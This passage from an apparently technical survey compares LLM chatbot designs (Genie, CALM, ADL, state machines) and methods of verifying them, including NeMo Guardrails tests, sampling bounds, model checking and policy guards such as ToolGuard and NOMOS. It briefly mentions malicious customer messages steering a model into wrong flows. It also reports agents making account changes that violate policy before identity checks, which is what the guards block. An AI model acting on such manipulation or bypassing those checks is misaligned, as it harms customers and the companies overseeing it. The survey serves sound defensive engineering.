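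The gap also widened as conversations went on. The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo's acts fell by about 43% from the start of a conversation to the end, while Genie's fell by about 8%. This fits the tests in which models forget rules over many turns, since Genie's runtime stores the details and checks the conditions itself.

In the course application, conversations averaged about 13 turns with Genie and 14 with GPT-4 Turbo. If every wrong act had ruined the conversation, and errors were independent, about 38% of students would have succeeded with Genie and 3% with GPT-4 Turbo. The actual success rates were 80% and 10%, so Genie's users must often have recovered from mistakes. Genie helps them recover by showing how it interpreted a request. For example, if a student asks for highly rated courses, the chatbot replies that it searched for ratings above 4.4, and a student who meant 4.0 can correct it.

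### The price of a worksheet

Genie makes two LLM calls per turn and cost about 25% more than the function-calling baseline. With GPT-4 Turbo, the translation took 1.1 seconds on average and the reply 4.3 seconds. A current model would probably be quicker.

The baseline's age matters more, because GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024 and the best models of 2026 would very likely complete many more than 21.8% of these tasks with function calling alone. Genie would also gain from a better model, but it already completes 82.8% of the tasks, so it has less room to improve.

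Genie may also have trouble with larger specifications. Joshi and colleagues saw a slight drop in performance between the restaurant assistant, which has two task worksheets, and the ticket assistant, which has seven. The LLM's translations were 93.8% accurate for restaurants and 85.8% for tickets. The number of worksheets may not be the reason, because accuracy was 94.1% for course enrolment, which has four task worksheets and the most fields of the three, 52. The ticket assistant also has far more conditions, 18 against two and three for the others. Three applications are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

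All worksheets currently go into the LLM's prompt. For assistants with more than about 20, the researchers suggest having the model pick the relevant ones first, but they haven't built this. Choosing the wrong worksheet would then cause the same kind of failure as a missed canonical form in Colang.

### CALM: commands from the model, steps from the author

Rasa's CALM system divides the work in a similar way but gives the author more control over the order of steps. The author writes flows that list the details to collect, as in the restaurant booking, but can also branch and jump. In one flow for transferring money, a customer without enough funds goes back to the step that asks for the amount.

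The LLM chooses its commands from a short list. It can start or cancel a flow, set a slot, ask for clarification, pass a question to the knowledge base, make small talk or hand over to a human. Bocklisch and colleagues give the example of a customer who corrects the amount of a transfer to 45 and asks for their balance in the same message. The LLM produces one command to set the amount and another to start the balance flow. It can also use context to interpret an answer. When the chatbot asks, "Are you traveling in economy class?" and the customer answers "sadly", the LLM sets the slot to true.

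Ordinary code then runs the flows and keeps them on a stack. The balance flow goes on top, runs to its end and comes off, and the transfer resumes where it stopped. The LLM can't edit the stack directly, so the researchers argue that a malicious customer can't override the business logic. A trick message could presumably still make the model start the wrong flow or put a false value in a slot.

CALM can partly handle specifications that are too long for the prompt by using a vector search to select the most similar flows. In the researchers' tests, the right flow was always among the top 20. Colang's search selects only five examples, which leaves less margin for error.

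The published evidence for CALM is thinner than Genie's. Bocklisch and colleagues built the same bank assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older intent-based design. They ran 71 test conversations, averaging nearly eight turns, in which customers followed the expected path, changed their minds or digressed. CALM passed 68 with 1,169 lines of code and data, while the older design passed 34 with 1,713. But the team used the same tests to guide development of both versions, so the scores are weak evidence of how either would handle unfamiliar conversations. The tests also varied what customers did, not how they phrased it. And because CALM was compared only with the older design, the result doesn't show whether flows beat an LLM with a good prompt.

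Rasa has since compared CALM with an assistant built in LangGraph, the agent framework that NVIDIA now supports. In Rasa's *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs*, the LangGraph assistant took 7.4 seconds per message and CALM took about 2.1. When users changed their minds, the LangGraph assistant cost 4.5 times as much as CALM. Rasa sells CALM, so these figures need an independent check, but CALM is plausibly faster and cheaper because a command is shorter than a chain of reasoning and tool calls.

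Rasa concedes that a company must first spend time encoding its process in a formal language, but argues that code generation makes this easy. That may be optimistic, because all eight chatbots that LLMs wrote for Rasa's older design needed repairs before they would run. CALM's simpler format should leave fewer files that could be inconsistent with one another.

### ADL: English where possible, steps where necessary

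*ADL* (Zeng and Yan, 2025) presents a language for customer service staff with little programming experience. Zeng and Yan think the LLM should do more, and they criticise NeMo Guardrails for requiring "more elaborate definitions when handling increasingly complex logic", though they don't test this claim.

An ADL chatbot consists of four types of agent. A knowledge-base agent answers questions from documents. An LLM agent follows instructions in English and calls functions. A flow agent follows written steps, with branches and loops, and hands over to another agent when something unexpected happens. An ensemble agent chooses which of the others should respond. A developer can write a book recommendation in English and the payment as a flow in the same file. A program called MICA translates the file into Python.

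The model determines nearly everything in an LLM agent, including the next question and when to call a function. In a flow agent, it mainly evaluates conditions written in English, such as whether the user has said they don't want anything else.

Zeng and Yan wrote two tasks from a Rasa bank demonstration in both CALM and ADL. Removing a payee can take one sentence in ADL, which tells the LLM to find out the payee's name, call the function and report the result. Blocking a card takes five numbered instructions in ADL, compared with nine named steps in CALM plus definitions of slots and replies.

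The shorter version also omits a step. In CALM, every path ends by updating the card's status. The published English instructions tell the LLM to call the update function if the customer declines a new card or gives a wrong address, but not if the customer orders a new card and confirms the address. An LLM that followed them exactly could leave a stolen card active, though it might make the call anyway because the agent's description mentions blocking the card.

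Having the whole design in one file makes some mistakes easier to see. In *Transforming Agent-based Chatbots with Declarative Programming*, Zeng and Yan show an ADL chatbot in which transferring money leads to adding a payee, which leads back to transferring money. The loop is visible in the ADL file, but for the equivalent Python program they could say only that loops were possible.

They report no measurements of ADL. They consider it an open question whether the simpler format gives a better chatbot, and call for a benchmark that could settle it.

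| Design | What the author writes | What the LLM decides | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genie | Fields, conditions and actions | What the message means, and how to word the reply | Three StarV2 domains and 62 users |
| CALM | Steps, branches, slots and replies | Which commands match the message | 71 test conversations and Rasa's cost comparison |
| ADL, LLM agent | Instructions in English | Nearly every step | No measurements |
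| ADL, flow agent | Steps and branches | Whether an English condition holds | No measurements |

### The case against a fixed policy

Zeng and Yan argue that nobody can hard-code every possible interaction, and that rigid chatbots fail once users have more freedom. They say CALM's control over the dialogue makes it poor at handling situations its author didn't foresee.

Genie and CALM answer part of this objection, since developers don't have to foresee the order in which users give details, or most corrections. But developers still have to foresee every kind of action. In Genie's ticket application, about a fifth of the errors occurred because a user refused to give a required detail and the chatbot couldn't continue, whereas a human clerk would probably have found a way around the problem.

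The function-calling baseline sometimes handled unexpected requests better. When one participant asked to change a reservation after booking it, GPT-4 Turbo explained that it couldn't and gave the restaurant's phone number. None of Genie's five acts is for declining a request and referring the user to someone who can help, so the developer would presumably have had to anticipate this one.

Better models could also weaken the case for a fixed policy. In Stanford's study, GPT-4 Turbo did best at restaurant booking, the most familiar of the three tasks, but completed none of the tickets. As models improve, more tasks may become as easy for them as restaurant bookings were in 2024. Company procedures are not that easy for them yet. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on written support workflows,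 and the best, GPT-5.4, passed 45% of the tests on average across five LLM judges.

But a weak result for prompts doesn't prove that a fixed policy would do better. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, compared the two approaches directly, using newer models, on 97 tasks from Sierra's fictional bank. One agent had only the standard prompt. A second also had three files of English advice on procedures, which the researchers call declarative, although they are closer to ADL's instructions than to a worksheet. A third was a state machine, a program that moved the conversation through fixed phases such as verification, planning and execution, and let the model use only certain tools in each.

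The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded when the researchers supplied the right bank documents.

| Model | Standard prompt | With English advice | State machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 52.7% | 49.5% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 46.2% | 48.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 28.1% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 20.8% | 17.7% | 18.8% |

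The state machine significantly lowered success for every model except Qwen. It also made the models less accurate at filling in the details of account changes in nine of ten conditions. When the models had to search for the documents on their own, all three agents did much worse and the state machine's disadvantage shrank.

This is the best evidence for the opposing view, but it tests a different kind of control from Genie's. These tasks often need eight or more changes to the bank's records, and the state machine forced all of them through one sequence of phases. A worksheet lists the information a particular task needs and lets the customer give it in any order. The five models also ran each task only once per condition, and none was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

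The state machine was built to block any account change until the agent had verified the customer's identity. With DeepSeek v4 Pro, it still let through at least one change before verification in 4.4% of tasks, about the same as the standard prompt. The check depended on the phase of the conversation, which the program sometimes got wrong.

Lim and colleagues then removed the phases and enforced the rule in the tools. The model could run the conversation freely, but software intercepted any attempt to change an account before verification and returned an instruction to verify first. None of the 467 changes went through without verification, and the success rate was 49.0%, slightly above the standard prompt's 46.2%. The cost per task rose from about 0.9 cents to 2.2 cents. They tested only one model, but the principle doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. A Genie worksheet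 applies the same kind of rule when it holds back a booking until the required fields are filled.

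## How can a developer verify a large dialogue specification?

Lim and colleagues built the identity check into the bank's tools, so a developer could have predicted from the code that it would work. But nobody can tell from code whether an LLM will recognise "my card won't stretch to it" as a request for a higher limit. Verifying a chatbot means answering three questions that need different methods.

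| Question | How the bank's chatbot could fail | What can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the specification match what the author wants? | The author forgot customers whose card is blocked | People who read it, with some help from software |
| Does the runtime follow the specification? | A software update breaks the `else` branch | Ordinary tests, or a proof |
| Does the LLM map customers' words onto the specification correctly? | The LLM labels the sofa message "ask for investment advice" | Only a sample of messages |

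A proof can only check the specification against another written description, and the author's intentions may not be written down. The developer can review the file, or some example conversations, with somebody who knows the procedure. Software can find rules that contradict each other, but a file with no contradictions may still omit a case, such as a blocked card.

The runtime is easier to verify. Its flow matching is deterministic, so a branch that works in a test should keep working until somebody changes the file or the software. Proving that every branch works at once would require an exact definition of the language, which Colang 1.0 lacks.

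A developer cannot check the LLM on every possible input, because customers can phrase a request in countless ways. Nobody has a formal definition of which sentences ask for a higher limit, either.

### Testing flows with a fake model

NeMo Guardrails 0.22.0 added a public testing module, described in NVIDIA's *Testing Your Guardrails Configuration*. The module's `FakeLLMModel` replaces the LLM and returns replies the developer scripted. `TestChat` runs a conversation and checks that the chatbot's answers match the expected text exactly.

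For the bank, a developer could make `check_identity` return a negative result, script the LLM's only reply as "ask to raise card limit", and send the message about the sofa. The test passes if the chatbot answers with the login request. Because the test makes no real LLM calls, the bank can run hundreds like it after every edit.

The same test would pass if the customer's message were "What's the weather like?", because the fake model returns its script whatever the customer types. The test checks the flow but not language understanding.

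This also lets a developer test what happens after a misunderstanding. The script could contain the synonym "request higher credit limit", followed by a next step that skips the identity check. The developer can then check whether the function that changes the limit still rejects requests from an unverified user.

If the chatbot makes more LLM calls than the script covers, the fake model raises an error. NVIDIA advises developers to treat this as a real bug, since a flow may have looped. A developer can also make every call fail, to see what customers get when the LLM provider is down.

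Tests can examine the prompt as well as the reply. After adding examples about availability, the restaurant's developer could check that "a table for four on Friday" still retrieves at least one booking example for the prompt. The LLM might still choose the wrong canonical form, but the developer would notice when an edit to one flow had affected another.

### Testing with a real model

The `nemoguardrails evaluate topical` command measures accuracy on single messages, and the `nemoguardrails eval` commands test a complete configuration. Both use a real LLM. For the `eval` commands, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Configuration*, the developer writes policies in English, such as answering only questions about the employee handbook, and a set of messages with the expected kind of response. The program collects the chatbot's replies, and people or another LLM judge whether each one complies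 with the policies.

The main score is the compliance rate, which NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* defines as the share of interactions to which a policy applies that comply with it. NVIDIA says experts should write the policies by hand. The bank then has a second description of what it wants, separate from the Colang file, and a disagreement between the two can expose a mistake in either.

The judge can be wrong too. NVIDIA recommends running it several times, having people label the interactions where its verdicts differ, and comparing its verdicts with a small set of human labels. The comparison matters most, because repeated runs won't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time.

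These commands are also a poor test of long procedures. In NVIDIA's examples of longer interactions, the file already contains the assistant's earlier replies, so the chatbot writes only the last one. Under the sample instructions, the judge also assesses only the final response. A chatbot could therefore pass even if it would have gone wrong on the second turn of a booking.

When a conversation goes wrong, the toolkit can produce a log of it. NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses* lists what the log can contain, including the activated rails, every LLM call with its prompt, and the conversation in Colang notation. Suppose a customer asks for a higher card limit and gets a refusal to discuss investments. If the Colang history contains "ask for investment advice", the LLM misread the message. If it contains "ask to raise card limit", the developer should look for the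 fault in the flows or the runtime.

Traces can be long. In one NVIDIA example, a simple greeting to a company chatbot activates six rails. In another sample log, one reply took five LLM calls and 2.85 seconds, including 1.40 seconds for dialog rails.

| Tool | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake model and `TestChat` | Flow logic and prewritten replies | Whether the LLM understands customers |
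| `evaluate topical` | Canonical forms, next steps and replies for single messages | Actions and whole conversations |
| `eval` | Whether replies comply with English policies | Earlier turns, if the file scripts them |
| Logs and `explain()` | Why one conversation went as it did | Every conversation nobody has run |

### How many runs are enough?

A developer who runs a test ten times without a failure may feel fairly safe. But suppose the chatbot really fails in a fraction *p* of such conversations. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer can reject any value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left is called the 95% upper bound:

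```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Where such a number occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | Most test messages per intent in NVIDIA's banking test |
| 10 | 26% | Runs per message in Stanford's booking test |
| 50 | 5.8% | Default sample size in NVIDIA's moderation and fact-checking tests |
| 299 | Just under 1% | |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | |

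If one run fails, the developer needs 473 runs instead of 299 to get below 1%.

A specification with 50 separate paths needs 50 × 299 = 14,950 runs at this standard, all without a failure. The computing would come to about $24 at CoDial's cost per conversation with Qwen 3, or about $5,700 at GPT-4o's cost per task in Sierra's shop test. Writing realistic messages and checking the results would probably cost much more.

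The formula assumes that the runs are independent. At temperature zero, a developer learns little more from sending the LLM the same sentence 299 times than from sending it once, so the test needs 299 different messages, chosen at random from what real customers write. LLM-generated messages are a weaker substitute because they may resemble each other more than customers' messages do.

The bound also assumes that the test catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, it rises from 1% to 2% for 299 runs. The bound applies only to the version tested, because a new model, or new examples that change the prompt, can invalidate it.

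Even if all this holds, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so a few of the 50 paths' bounds may be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 50 at once, the developer would need about 688 runs per path, or 34,400 in total.

Testing 299 conversations drawn at random from all the bank's traffic is much easier. If none failed, that would put the overall failure rate below 1%, but the sample could still miss a rare path that always fails. If customers take that path in one conversation out of 1,000, the sample has a 74% chance of missing it.

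A developer can reduce the testing further by testing the flows with the fake model and sampling only the LLM's decisions. If the 50 paths use ten canonical forms, 2,990 messages would test every form to the 1% standard. The guarantee is weaker, though, because a booking takes several decisions and any of them can fail.

### Proving something about every conversation

Model checking, a method from hardware and software engineering, can verify some properties without sampling. The developer describes the system as a finite set of states and writes the property in a formal logic. A program then explores every reachable state and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of steps that breaks it.

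The restaurant booking is small enough for this. Its 16 combinations of details become at most 64 states if the model also records whether the customer has confirmed and whether the booking has gone through. One property to check might be that the chatbot never books before the customer confirms:

```
(not book) W confirmed
```

`W` means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, if it ever does.

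The developer doesn't have to predict the LLM's behaviour, because the verification model can allow the LLM to produce any canonical form at any turn. If a property still holds, giving a message the wrong canonical form can't violate it. But no such proof can show that a customer who wants a table will get one, because the verification model also allows the LLM to assign the wrong form at every turn.

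The formula above also misses a case. If a customer confirms Friday and then changes the date to Saturday, the formula allows the chatbot to book Saturday without asking again. The author surely meant that the customer must confirm the final details, but a model checker would only check the formula as written.

Software can help write such formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), for example, uses a neural network to translate English requirements into temporal logic, then checks the formulas with a logic library. This check can catch a malformed formula, but a well-formed one may still omit the changed date.

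NVIDIA's testing tools don't include a model checker, so the developer would have to build the finite model from the Colang file. It is simpler to measure the design with a short script, which can list canonical forms with few examples, forms that no flow uses, and nearly identical examples that belong to different forms. Such a script would have flagged the single example of a booking request in Stanford's fixed-order program. These metrics only identify places to check, since a form with few examples may work well.

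### Turning a written policy into code

Most recent work on formal checks concerns what a chatbot does with its tools, not the course of the conversation. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm. The software can enforce this rule exactly, but someone has to write the company's policy in the rule language.

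*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that uses an LLM to write and test code that enforces a company's policy. ToolGuard first matches each passage of the policy to the tools it restricts and makes up requests that comply with the passage or violate it. The LLM turns these examples into tests and rewrites the guard code until it passes or the attempts run out. While the chatbot runs, the guard code checks each tool call before the call takes effect.

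The tests come from the same reading of the policy as the code, so a guard can pass them all and still enforce the wrong rule. The researchers therefore wrote 61 more tests by hand. On average across the tools, the best guards passed 82% of these when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when the whole process was automatic. Lengthening the airline's policy with irrelevant rules lowered GPT-4o's score for finding the relevant passages from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73.

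Even imperfect guards raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The share of these tasks that succeeded on all ten runs rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. But a guard that runs before a tool call can't detect when the agent should have called a tool and didn't. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* offers ToolGuard as a component for developers who build agents visually.

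### Checking an answer step by step

Amazon applies formal logic to what a chatbot tells customers. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe its Automated Reasoning checks, which are available in the company's Bedrock service. Their example is a park with these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in low season.
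- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits. A credit costs 60 cents and is worth a dollar, and the park sells them in fives. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

Before the chatbot is deployed, an LLM translates the policy into variables and logical rules. For example, one rule sets the admission fee to 0.75 times the base fee in low season. The software checks for contradictory rules and unused variables, and an expert can inspect and correct the result.

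When the chatbot answers, three LLM calls separately translate the question and answer into the same notation. The premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is low season, and the budget is $35.40, and the conclusion is that the visitor may not enter. A solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, compares the three translations. By default, the service proceeds only if all three agree.

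The solver then tests the conclusion against the policy. It finds one case in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount and $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Spent on credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.13 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by buying credits, with six cents to spare. The service therefore doesn't approve the answer and returns both cases so that the chatbot can correct itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the answer when the researchers asked them to check it.

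The exact verdict is "satisfiable", meaning that the answer may or may not be true. Most visitors would call the answer false, since they can buy the credits. The verdict is milder because the translation leaves the number of credits open instead of encoding the question of whether any number would be enough.

#### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4% on a set of questions about policy documents, using rules that no human had corrected. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%, so they also report the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was only 14.9%.

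In 1,689 decisions, Amazon's service approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 5.6% of its approvals were mistaken. Three LLM judges who all had to agree approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so 7.6% of their approvals were mistaken. Much of the service's high soundness came from approving fewer answers. It also took 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

Human correction improved the results in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. Without it, the service approved 11 of 44 correct statements and 2 wrong ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 correct statements and none of the 18 wrong ones. With only 18 wrong statements tested, the upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals is still about 15%, and the team had used some of the test statements while making the corrections.

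The corrections show why the work needs people. The policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that. In another case, the solver found that one rule denied refunds to everyone who missed a flight that had operated, while another granted them to passengers denied boarding. The policy listed denied boarding as an exception in a later section, but the automatic translation had failed to connect it to the general rule.

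A developer can realistically read every rule for a refund policy, but hardly for a large manual. The service produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document.

### The unproved step

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often translations from English go wrong. They had an LLM extract rules for tool calls from the airline and shop policies in Sierra's tests. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform the authentication, so no conversation could start. Another rule would have required customers' approval before the agent could check a flight's status.

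Their software checks each rule against the list of tools, without an LLM or a theorem prover. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules because they couldn't have worked. A frontier model made this kind of mistake too. Six of its 91 rules relied on information that the tool doesn't receive.

Because a rule can pass these checks and still be wrong, the researchers replayed recorded conversations to see which calls the rules would have blocked. In a trial domain, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in conversations that had ended successfully. A bank with old transcripts could run the same test before deploying new rules.

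With the rules in force, the share of account-changing calls that violated the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. But to count violations, the researchers needed their own formal version of the policy. Under a more permissive reading of just one clause, on when the customer has to confirm, the share before the rules was 36.8%.

*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) gives more examples of such errors, from an audit of coded rules for Sierra's older test. One rule counted a reservation as named only if the customer gave its six-character code, although customers usually describe the trip. Another treated a booking from JFK as unrequested because the customer had said "New York".

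Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an LLM translated the airline's policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests.

Even with a more rigorous proof system, somebody still has to judge whether the formal policy means the same as the English one. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Without it, agents built on small models made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and with it they made none.

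Some rules also need an LLM each time the software applies them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the shop's rules depend on records that a program can look up, such as the status of an order. The airline's rules depend partly on what customers say, such as their reason for cancelling. An LLM has to interpret their words before the software can apply such a rule, and a developer can test that interpretation only on a sample of messages.
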